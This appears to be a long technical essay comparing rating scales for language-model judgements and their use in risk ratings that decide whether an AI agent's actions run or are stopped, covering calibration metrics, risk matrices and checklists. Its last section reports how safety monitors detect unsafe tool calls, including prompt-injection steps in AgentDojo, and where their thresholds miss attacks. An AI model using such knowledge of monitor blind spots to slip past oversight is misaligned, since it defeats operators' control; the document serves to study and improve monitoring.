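The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong answers have high ratings, meta-d′ is about 2. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0, because a high rating then gives no information about whether an answer is right.

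Dai and Wang calculate the efficiency ratio by dividing meta-d′ by d′, which is meant to measure how well the model performs the task itself. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information the model had for telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower ratio means that they reflect only some of it.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
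| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, large | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3, small | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

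Every model did best on the 0 to 20 scale and worst on the 0 to 5 scale. The averages for 0 to 10, 0 to 50 and 0 to 100 are almost the same, so performance doesn't steadily improve or decline as levels are added.

In a second set of tests, Dai and Wang kept 100 as the top of the scale and raised the bottom. GPT-5.2's ratio was 0.92 on the full scale, 0.90 from 20 to 100, 0.81 from 40 to 100 and 0.69 from 60 to 100. All six main models lost efficiency on the shortest scale. They did not spread their ratings over the remaining range, and evidently did not start using 80 for middling confidence when told that 60 meant none. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the full scale but only about 3 on the scale from 60 to 100.

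On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, although they are only 7 of the 36 numbers. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of the answers, depending on the model, were clearly outside the range. An agent's software would need a rule for these answers. If it treated them like OpenHands' UNKNOWN label, which makes the agent wait for approval by default, the worst of these models would interrupt the user on about one action in five for this reason alone.

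### The cut-offs behind the 0-to-20 result

The gain on the 0-to-20 scale is hard to interpret, partly because a fixed cut-off divides each scale differently. Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95, and counted a rating as high only if it was above the cut-off.

| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
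| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

In an invented example, a model is completely sure of 50% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, nearly sure of another 30% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and less sure of the rest. It writes 20, 19 and 15 for these three levels of certainty on a scale from 0 to 20, and 10, 9 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

With a cut-off of 0.9, both 20 and 19 count as high on the longer scale, so H is 80%, F is 40% and meta-d′ is 1.09. On the shorter scale only 10 counts as high, so H is 50%, F is 20% and meta-d′ is 0.84. The model ranks its answers in the same order on both scales, with an AUROC of 0.72 each time. Yet meta-d′ differs by 0.25, more than the average difference of 0.14 that Dai and Wang found between these two scales. They say they report results for both cut-offs, but their tables give one figure per scale, with no indication of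 which cut-off was used.

The same problem affects their other scales. The Llama models' favoured value of 90 converts to exactly 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 100, which counts as low, but to 0.93 on the scale from 0 to 97, which counts as high. Dai and Wang attribute a small loss of efficiency on the 0-to-97 scale to the absence of 100 as a favourite number, but the cut-off also classifies a rating of 90 differently on the two scales. GPT-5.2's favoured 95 converts to 0.95 on the full scale but only 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100, which is below both cut-offs. That can't explain the smaller loss on the scale from 40 to 100, where 95 still converts to more than 0.9.

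The efficiency ratio has another problem because Dai and Wang define both d′ and meta-d′ by the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off. Usually, d′ comes from the answers themselves, for example from how often a person says "left" when a dot appeared on the left and when it appeared on the right. If Dai and Wang's two cut-offs are the same, the ratio is always 1. If they differ, the ratio compares two cut-offs on one set of ratings and doesn't measure how much of the model's information its confidence reflects. They may have calculated d′ another way, but the paper doesn't describe one.

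The results also suggest that d′ depended on the scale. GPT-5.2 and Maverick both gained 0.08 in meta-d′ when the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20, but GPT-5.2's ratio rose by 0.03 and Maverick's by 0.07. Dividing meta-d′ by the ratio gives the d′ that Dai and Wang must have used. Maverick's d′ fell from about 2.01 to 1.94, although it answered slightly more questions correctly on the shorter scale. If its d′ had stayed the same, its ratio would have risen to 0.86 instead of 0.89.

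Dai and Wang repeated the comparison at other temperatures and, for GPT-5.2, with other prompts. The ratio rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Maverick every time, and by the same amounts on all three test sets. They take the agreement across temperatures and prompts as a sign of robustness. However, their 95% interval for GPT-5.2's gain in meta-d′ is 0.03 to 0.14, or roughly 0.015 to 0.07 in the ratio. With that much uncertainty, the gains should have varied more between test sets.

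On MMLU, GPT-5.2 and Maverick spread their ratings more widely on the scale from 0 to 20 than on the scale from 0 to 100, a finding in favour of the shorter scale that doesn't depend on any cut-off. The entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings rose from 1.48 bits on the longer scale to 2.85 bits on the shorter one, or from about 2.8 to 7.2 effective levels. Maverick's rose from about 3.9 to 8.1 effective levels. Rescaling alone, such as writing 19 instead of 95, would not have increased the entropy.

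A larger number of effective levels would give an operator more useful thresholds only if the new distinctions are related to correctness. The extra values that Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered were barely related to it. Comparing AUROC across Dai and Wang's scales would help settle whether their new distinctions are, but they report AUROC only for the scale from 0 to 100, and some of those values conflict with their other figures.

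### Ratings of texts

Experiments with human reference scores avoid these problems, although they involve different judgements. Stureborg and colleagues report the rank agreement (Kendall's τ) between GPT-4's single ratings of news summaries and experts' ratings on each of four criteria.

| Scale | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
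| 1–10 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.366 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| 1–100 | 0.463 | 0.423 | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.383 |

Ten levels worked better than five on every criterion. Going from ten to a hundred slightly improved the ratings of coherence, made little difference to consistency, and worsened the ratings on the other two criteria. Relevance accounted for about two thirds of the overall loss. The best scale therefore depended on the criterion, even for one model rating one set of texts. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently.

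Stureborg and colleagues also tested two ways of writing the same 13-level scale. In one, GPT-4 gave a whole number from 1 to 5 and could add "strong" or "weak", as in "weak 4". In the other, it wrote the equivalent number, such as 3.67. Agreement was 0.369 with the words and 0.413 with the numbers, both higher than with plain whole numbers from 1 to 5. The experiment concerned summaries, not risk labels, but a developer who wants to divide MEDIUM might also get different results from "high MEDIUM" and from a number.

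In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the range without fixing the number of levels. Six models and twelve graduate students rated 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. Raters could give the same 74% rating as 3.7, 7.4 or 74. The results therefore concern the effect of changing the range and don't show that six levels are better than eleven or 101.

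They averaged the models' scores and the students' scores separately for each item, then compared the two sets of averages using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 only when the sets are identical. Unlike Kendall's τ, it falls if the models score everything lower than the students do or use a narrower range, even when both rank the items in the same order.

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
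| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Overall, the models agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. But the 0–10 scale was best for chatbot answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B agreed most with people on the 0–100 scale. Each task had only 25 items. Even with 150 items, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89. Using the same items on every scale makes the comparison more precise than this interval suggests, but the gap of 0.013 between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales is still very small.

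The poor result for the scale from 0 to 10 may be due more to the students than to the models. The six models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale (0.950) than on the other two (0.944 and 0.947). Agreement among the six male students was 0.904 on the scale from 0 to 5 but only 0.836 on the scale from 0 to 10, while agreement among the six female students barely changed. The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, and their agreement with the women by only 0.026. A few inconsistent students could therefore account for much of the poor result.

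Li and colleagues also compared each model's own ratings across the three scales on thousands of items, without using human ratings. After the scores were converted to a common range, they agreed closely for toxicity (0.949 on average) and moral choices (0.958), but less well for chatbot answers (0.740). Mistral 7B, the smallest model, reached only 0.479 on chatbot answers. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

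Temperature may matter as much as the choice of scale. When Li and colleagues reran Gemini at four temperatures, its agreement with people on the scale from 0 to 100 ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a wider spread than the difference between the best and worst scales in the overall results.

Toxicity is the closest of these tasks to risk, and a larger experiment tested it with newer models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences for toxicity and another 500 for sentiment. The models gave their ratings as whole numbers from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3 and from 0 to 100, and as decimals from 0 to 1. People had already rated the same sentences from 1 to 7.

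Once converted to the scale the human raters used, the models' scores were off by an average of 0.44 points on the two finer scales and 0.55 on the two seven-level ones. Rounding explains some of the finer scales' advantage. The human score for each sentence was an average over 10 or 15 people, so it could be a fraction such as 3.4. A perfect judge who had to answer in whole numbers would still be off by about a quarter of a point on average. The finer scales reduce that error even if the model's judgement is no better.

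The two seven-level scales offer a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their numbers. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between the two ends. A non-toxic sentence belongs at −3, but "neutral" seems a reasonable description of it. On a risk scale centred on 0, the same confusion could lead models to rate harmless actions 0, which is halfway to the maximum. The overrating of toxicity shrank when the prompt explained the scores in more detail.

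### Problems with a calculable answer

Unlike these text ratings, the problems in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) have correct answers that can be calculated. Suppose 10% of people have a condition, and a test gives a positive result for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. In a group of 100 people, nine with the condition and nine without it test positive, so a person who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. The correct answer is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 13.

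Jhang preregistered the analysis for a test in which four models solved similar problems on scales from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 and 0 to 15. Some problems gave the information as percentages and others as counts of people.

| Format of the problem | Added error on 0–13 | Added error on 0–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Counts | 8.2 points | 11.5 points |

These figures are increases in average error, in percentage points, compared with the scale from 0 to 100, and all four were statistically reliable. Rounding can't explain them, because whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 13 are 7.7 percentage points apart, and rounding to the nearest one produces an average error of only about 1.9 points. The models probably had trouble expressing their estimates on an unfamiliar scale.

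When the information came as percentages and the scale ran from 0 to 100, 31% of responses contained a number that matched one in the question. On the two shorter scales, no more than 2% did. But when Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and allowed for small differences, the rate of matches did not change reliably. Changing the scale can thus remove suspicious matches from the written numbers while making the estimates less accurate.

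In an earlier, exploratory part of the study, the effect varied widely between models. With problems in story form, Qwen3-8B had an average error of 32.9 points on the scale from 0 to 100 and 21.4 on the scale from 0 to 13. Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, did better on the scale from 0 to 100, with an average error of 6.4 points compared with 15.1 on the scale from 0 to 13. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had errors below half a point on every scale, including one from 0 to 7. A model that works through the calculation before answering may have little trouble with the conversion. In a simpler task, which required a weighted average of two groups, all five models did best on the scale from 0 to 100.

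### Why the best scale varies

The experiments disagree partly because they reward different things.

| Experiment | Measure | Best scale | Worst scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | separation of right and wrong answers at a fixed cut-off | 0–20 | 0–5 |
| Stureborg and colleagues | same order as experts | 1–10 | 1–5 |
| Li and colleagues | same scores as students | 0–5, with fractions | 0–10, with fractions |
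| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | average error against human scores | 0–1 and 0–100 | the two seven-level scales |
| Jhang, preregistered test | average error against a calculated answer | 0–100 | 0–13 and 0–15 |

If a model rates everything a little too low on one scale, Kendall's τ stays the same, the intraclass correlation falls, and meta-d′ depends on whether the shift moves a favoured value across the cut-off. Changing the measure can therefore change which scale performs best, even with the same ratings.

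The coarse scales also differ in whether they allow decimals. GPT-4 had only five possible answers on Stureborg and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, while the models in Li and colleagues' experiment could give answers such as 3.7. The poor result in the first study therefore doesn't contradict the good result in the second.

How much ratings change depends partly on the model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares confidence ratings across prompts with different wordings and ranges, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 10, and reports that larger models gave more stable ratings. Results from Mistral 7B or Qwen3-8B may therefore overstate how much a larger model's ratings would change.

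Changing the scale can also change the thing being rated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer as well. Dai and Wang's models wrote an answer and a rating in the same response, so a new scale could have led to different answers. Overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but individual answers may still have changed. An OpenHands agent likewise writes its command and its risk rating in one output. To be sure that both sets of ratings refer to the same actions, a developer testing a new scale would need to keep the commands fixed and change only the rating prompt.

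### Choosing a scale for risk ratings

These results help rule out some scales for risk ratings, but they don't justify adopting 0 to 20, or any other range, without a test. Odd ranges produced invalid answers, and raising the lower end made ratings bunch together. Both findings come from simple counts that don't depend on Dai and Wang's cut-offs. A scale centred on 0 made toxicity ratings too high. A conventional range that starts at 0 avoids these problems, and 0–10, 0–20 and 0–100 are all reasonable candidates.

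An operator who changes the range also has to choose the threshold again. A rating of 90 out of 100 is equivalent to 18 out of 20, but a model may not give the two ratings to the same cases. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's most common rating out of 100 was 95, which corresponds to 19 out of 20. But on the scale from 0 to 20, 61% of its ratings were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. If risk ratings shifted in the same way, many actions would end up on the other side of a threshold that the operator had converted by division.

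The fairest way to compare two scales is to set a separate threshold on each so that both produce the same number of false alarms. For example, an operator with 200 actions known to be dangerous and a large sample of benign ones could set each threshold to stop about 2% of the benign actions, then compare how many of the dangerous actions each scale stops. If so many actions share the same rating on one scale that no threshold stops about 2%, that is already a reason to prefer the other.

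Now suppose the scale from 0 to 20 catches 12 dangerous actions that the scale from 0 to 100 misses, and misses 4 that the other catches. The net gain is 8 actions out of 200, or four percentage points. If the two scales were equally good, each of those 16 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The operator would have some reason to prefer the shorter scale, but should test both scales on more dangerous actions before relying on it.

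## Describing the levels, giving examples and splitting the question

A developer can ask a model to "rate the risk from 0 to 10" and leave the meaning of a 5 up to the model, or tie some of the eleven points to observable facts.

| Rating | Level description |
|---|---|
| 0 | The action only reads data |
| 5 | The action changes something, and the user can reverse the change |
| 10 | The action irreversibly changes data that other people use |

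These descriptions make it possible to check a rating. For example, they show that a model is wrong to give a 5 to a command that overwrites a shared file with no backup, which nobody could determine from the numbers alone.

Like OpenHands' list, this table underrates the password upload from the first section because the upload changes nothing, unless the developer makes the description of 10 also cover disclosing private data.

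### Tests of level descriptions

Employers use behaviourally anchored scales to make human ratings more comparable. To build one for nurses, for example, designers collect short accounts of what nurses have done and ask several experienced people to place each account on the scale. They keep the accounts that most of these people put at about the same point. Raters then compare what they saw with these accounts, so they rely less on their own idea of "average".

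Britain's National Health Service uses observable facts in parts of its severity scale. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives an adapted version, in which harm has low severity if it adds 1 to 3 days to a hospital stay, medium severity if it adds 4 to 15, and high severity if it adds more. Other parts of the scale are vaguer, such as "impacts on a small number of patients".

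*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) describes a similar test in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The full prompt included the evaluation criteria, a description of each score and a reference answer worth 5. The table shows how well the models' ratings, averaged over five attempts, correlated with human ratings.

| Prompt included | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
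|---|---|---|
| Criteria with level descriptions, and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria with level descriptions only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria and descriptions helped two to three times as much without a reference answer as with one. They raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.151 without one and by 0.075 with one. A proposed command usually has no reference answer, so if the result applies to risk ratings at all, the larger gain may be the better estimate.

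The table can't show how much of the gain came from the level descriptions, because Yamauchi and colleagues replaced both the descriptions and the criteria with a general list of qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. In a further test, keeping the criteria but describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five scores, so they question whether the middle descriptions are needed.

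The middle descriptions may matter more for a risk scale than this result suggests. Correlation largely ignores a uniform shift, but if a model gives 4s where people would give 3s, a threshold of 4 stops many more actions. It therefore makes sense to describe at least the levels on either side of the threshold. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on the Salamandra language models, describes every level so that the meaning of each score is known, although it cites research suggesting that scores without descriptions may agree better with people's.

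Consistent ratings don't prove that the descriptions work. When GPT-4o reasoned before scoring, its five attempts agreed with one another equally well with and without the criteria, but the ratings without criteria were further from people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for several models judging the same material. Clarifying the scoring guide made the models agree more with one another, but not with people.

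### Scored examples

When words don't define the levels precisely enough, examples can show a model where the levels lie. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the clock drawings that GPT-5 had tended to score too close to the middle. They showed GPT-5 30 scored drawings, five for each score from 0 to 5, before the drawing it had to rate. In a separate test, they removed the medical terms from the prompt and described the task as a general assessment of image quality.

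| Prompt | Average error (points) | Drawings worth 5 that got a 5 | Drawings worth 0 that got a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 22% | 35% |
| With 30 examples | 0.56 | 52% | 41% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 5% | 37% |

The examples more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy on the best drawings. Its average error also fell, so it was not simply giving more 5s. But on the worst drawings, it scored only six more of the 97 correctly, which could be due to chance.

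Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compression is intrinsic to the models, because neither change removed it. That conclusion fits the bottom of the scale better than the top, where GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that should score 5 ranged from 5% to 52% depending on the prompt. Its accuracy on drawings that should score 0 barely changed, but both tests apparently kept the same definition of 0. If GPT-5 applied that definition too strictly, rewording it might have helped more than adding examples.

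Removing the medical terms was meant to test whether they made GPT-5 cautious about extreme scores. Its errors grew without them, so the terms had probably been helping it understand the task. A developer who rewords a risk prompt to sound less alarming might also remove useful context.

A single example can bias a model's scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* began with the observation that, for a financial advice assistant, adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In its experiments, several models tended to give scores close to the example's when the example was scored between 1 and 4. An example scored 5 didn't have this effect and improved agreement with people. A risk prompt whose only example is rated MEDIUM might therefore draw the ratings of other actions toward MEDIUM. Zhang and colleagues' set of examples, with equal numbers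 at every score, is less likely to favour one level.

### The order of the levels and the symbols for them

Ratings can change even when the meaning of every level stays the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* had five models rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5, first with the level descriptions in ascending order. It then reversed or shuffled the descriptions, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table gives the share of 2,780 answers whose score changed.

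| Model | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most changes were small. Reversing the list changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points across only the scores that changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since a hosted model can write slightly different reasoning before its score even at temperature 0.

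The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every model except Qwen3-8B, so many of the increases and decreases must have cancelled out. An operator who reversed the descriptions in a risk prompt might therefore see as many actions stopped as before and not notice that some of them were different.

The paper recommends unconventional formats such as a reversed list or letter grades, but the evidence for them is weak. On the 2,780 answers, reversing the list improved the rank correlation with human scores for all five models, by 0.016 on average. On another 2,001 answers with human scores, the average gain was only 0.002. Letters and Roman numerals helped some models and hurt others.

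The numbers on a scale can also change how people and models use it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites a survey in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on both ranges, then converted the grades to a common scale. On one set of difficult prompts, the average grade was 97.6 using −5 to 5 and 93.3 using 0 to 10. On a set of science questions, the averages were 75.9 and 77.8, respectively. Without human grades, we can't tell which range was more accurate.

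In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt with reordered levels as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. For a risk scale, this would mean rechecking the threshold after reordering the levels.

### Separate ratings for severity and likelihood

Asking for severity and likelihood separately lets the software combine them by a fixed rule, instead of leaving the weighing to the model.

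The answers may still influence each other. Sunkavalli found that when a model gave several sub-scores for an essay in one call, the scores reflected a shared impression of the essay, known as a halo effect. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. An alarming command might likewise lead a model to rate the harm as both severe and likely, so separate calls may be worth their extra cost.

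The software can multiply a probability by an amount of money to get the expected loss, but multiplying level numbers is less sound. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, points out that an aviation safety chart made by multiplying level numbers implies that one risk is exactly twice another, although the levels only show order.

The product can even put two actions in the wrong order. Suppose there are five levels of likelihood, from 1 in 10,000 up to certainty, and five of severity, from $10 up to $100,000, with each level ten times the one below. An action that is certain to cost $10 has likelihood 5 and severity 1, so the product is 5. An action with a 1 in 100 chance of costing $100 has likelihood 3 and severity 2, so the product is 6. Yet the expected loss is $10 for the first action and only $1 for the second. Adding the levels gives 6 and 5, the correct order, because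 the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(likelihood × severity) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a label to each combination of likelihood and severity. It can reliably order two actions when one is higher on both scales and the labels differ. Tony Cox's 2008 analysis showed that it can fail badly when the more severe harms are less likely. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, a grid with two levels of likelihood and two of severity. It assigns HIGH if both are high, LOW if both are low, and MEDIUM otherwise. The following version uses invented dollar amounts and divides likelihood at 50% and severity at $50,000.

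| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $5,000 | MEDIUM | $3,500 |
| B | 40% | $35,000 | LOW | $14,000 |

The labels, including this pair, are the wrong way round. If the chance of harm starts at 75% and falls by one percentage point for every $1,000 of loss, every MEDIUM action has an expected loss below $12,500 and every LOW action has one of at least $12,500. Software that stopped MEDIUM actions would do worse than software that chose which actions to stop at random.

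Cox also worked out which layouts avoid the most serious contradictions. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions. Every HIGH risk must exceed every LOW one, a small increase in both likelihood and severity must not turn LOW directly into HIGH, and equal risks must get the same label as far as the grid allows. Only one three-by-three layout meets these conditions.

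| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH |
| Medium likelihood | LOW | MEDIUM | MEDIUM |
| Low likelihood | LOW | LOW | LOW |

The bottom row can't contain HIGH because it includes likelihoods close to zero, where the expected loss is tiny however severe the harm. But the row also includes the script with a 1% chance of deleting a $200,000 database, which is rated LOW despite an expected loss of $2,000. The layout is consistent, but it underrates the rare disasters that an operator may most want to review.

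Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections tended to be rarer (rank correlation −0.81). The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although the risks it labelled low differed by a factor of 1,000. They found a reversal only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these cases, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were labelled medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was labelled low.

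They conclude that a matrix can inform decisions but shouldn't drive them. In an agent that stops actions automatically, the label does drive the decision, so multiplying numerical estimates is safer if the model can give reasonable ones.

### Rare events

Whole numbers from 0 to 100 are a poor way to express small probabilities. The smallest one above zero is 1%, and a model that tends to answer in multiples of five may use nothing between 0 and 5. An order-of-magnitude scale uses steps of a fixed factor, such as ten, so it can distinguish between the probabilities of rare events.

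| True chance of losing a $200,000 database | Nearest whole percentage | Order-of-magnitude level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | $2 |

With percentages, the software would calculate an expected loss of zero in the last two cases. If the model wrote 5 to be cautious, the software would calculate $10,000 for both. With levels at every power of ten, including 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, rounding to the nearest one changes the estimate by a factor of at most about 3.2. These levels give less detail near the top, where chances of 40% and 90% would both round to certainty. Vatanpour and colleagues used tenfold steps because the infection rates in their data ranged from less than one in a million donors to nine in ten.

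Dai and Wang, Li and colleagues, and Jhang all tested changes of range on linear scales, so their experiments don't show how well models would use powers of ten. Jhang's models made larger errors on unfamiliar ranges such as 0 to 13. Phrases like "1 in 1,000" are much more common in ordinary writing, which might help models use them, but some could also become new favoured values.

A finer scale doesn't ensure that the model can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and checking takes a lot of data. If the model rates an action's chance of harm at 1 in 100,000 when the true chance is 1 in 10,000, an operator would need to observe about 30,000 such actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful outcome. It is easier to test whether the model correctly ranks pairs of rare dangers for which people already know which is more likely.

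### Adding up yes-or-no checks

A developer can also replace the rating with several yes-or-no questions and count the answers that indicate danger. For an agent's action, the checks might be:

1. Does it delete or overwrite anything without a backup?
2. Does it affect data or systems that other people use?
3. Does it need administrator privileges?
4. Does it go beyond what the user asked for?
5. Does it send data outside?

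Each yes-or-no answer is easier to check than a score. The developers of Salamandra chose yes-or-no scoring for some criteria because even experts had trouble telling five levels apart. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared model and human judgements of reports written by research agents. Agreement, measured by macro F1, averaged about 0.73 with only yes and no as choices and 0.55 with a middle option added. Random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common answers and 0.33 with three, so part of the difference comes from having fewer options.

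If a question is split into five checks and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 23% of actions will have at least one wrong answer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each check against answers known to be correct, because a single reliability figure for the whole list doesn't show these errors.

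Adding up the answers also creates ties. Five checks can produce 32 patterns of answers but only six totals. If all the patterns were equally common, two randomly chosen actions would have the same pattern about 3% of the time and the same total about 25% of the time. For example, the unrequested upload of the password file gets a yes on checks 4 and 5. A software update on a shared server that the user requested gets a yes on checks 2 and 3. Both score 2, so no threshold on the total can separate them.

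Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would give every pattern its own total, but they would also make check 5 count for more than all the others combined. Uploading a public test report at the user's request would score 16, while using administrator privileges to delete a shared database that has no backup, without being asked, would score 15. Here it would be better to change check 5 so that it applies only when the action sends private data outside.

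## Scales applied to agent actions

Most of the ratings discussed so far concern confidence, texts or pictures, but some systems rate agents' tool calls. Their published figures show what different thresholds can achieve.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed tool call, then rate the call's harmfulness as 0, 0.5 or 1. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that rates each call NONE, LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL, mostly by comparing it with written rules. Amazon's Bedrock service returns severity scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, according to AWS's *Score definitions*.

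| Scale | Values | What assigns the rating | Thresholds that can stop some calls and let others run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | 3 | a language model | 2 |
| Yang | 5 | written rules, optionally with a language model | 4 |
| AWS | 6 | a model that AWS runs | 5 |

Bedrock's scale is the finest of the three, but it measures how strongly a text matches a category such as hate, violence or prompt injection (text written to take control of a model), not the risk of an action. A command that deletes a live database contains no hateful or violent language, so it might score 0 in most categories. AWS distinguishes this severity score from the score that Bedrock returns for personal data, which measures the model's confidence that the data is present. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore mean something different for each score.

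### Operating points with three ratings

Mou and colleagues tested several models on steps from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. They labelled 868 steps safe and 352 unsafe, and left out steps that served the attacker but changed nothing. The models included GPT-4o, two Qwen models and TS-Guard, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained for the task.

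They report accuracy and recall (the detection rate), once with 0.5 counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from these figures. With 0.5 counted as unsafe, GPT-4o classified 680 of the 1,220 steps correctly (55.74%). These included all 352 unsafe steps, so it classified 328 of the 868 safe steps correctly and flagged the other 540 as unsafe, a false-alarm rate of 62.2%.

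| Model | Detection, stopping 0.5 and 1 | False alarms | Detection, stopping only 1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62.2% | 99.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 25.5% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 78.3% | 45.6% | 13.5% |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% | 52.8% | 0.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 removes two thirds of GPT-4o's false alarms and misses only three unsafe steps. The same change cuts TS-Guard's detection rate from 89.5% to 52.8%. The two models evidently use the middle rating, 0.5, differently. GPT-4o gave it to 41% of the safe steps and less than 1% of the unsafe ones, while TS-Guard gave it to 7% of the safe steps and 37% of the unsafe ones.

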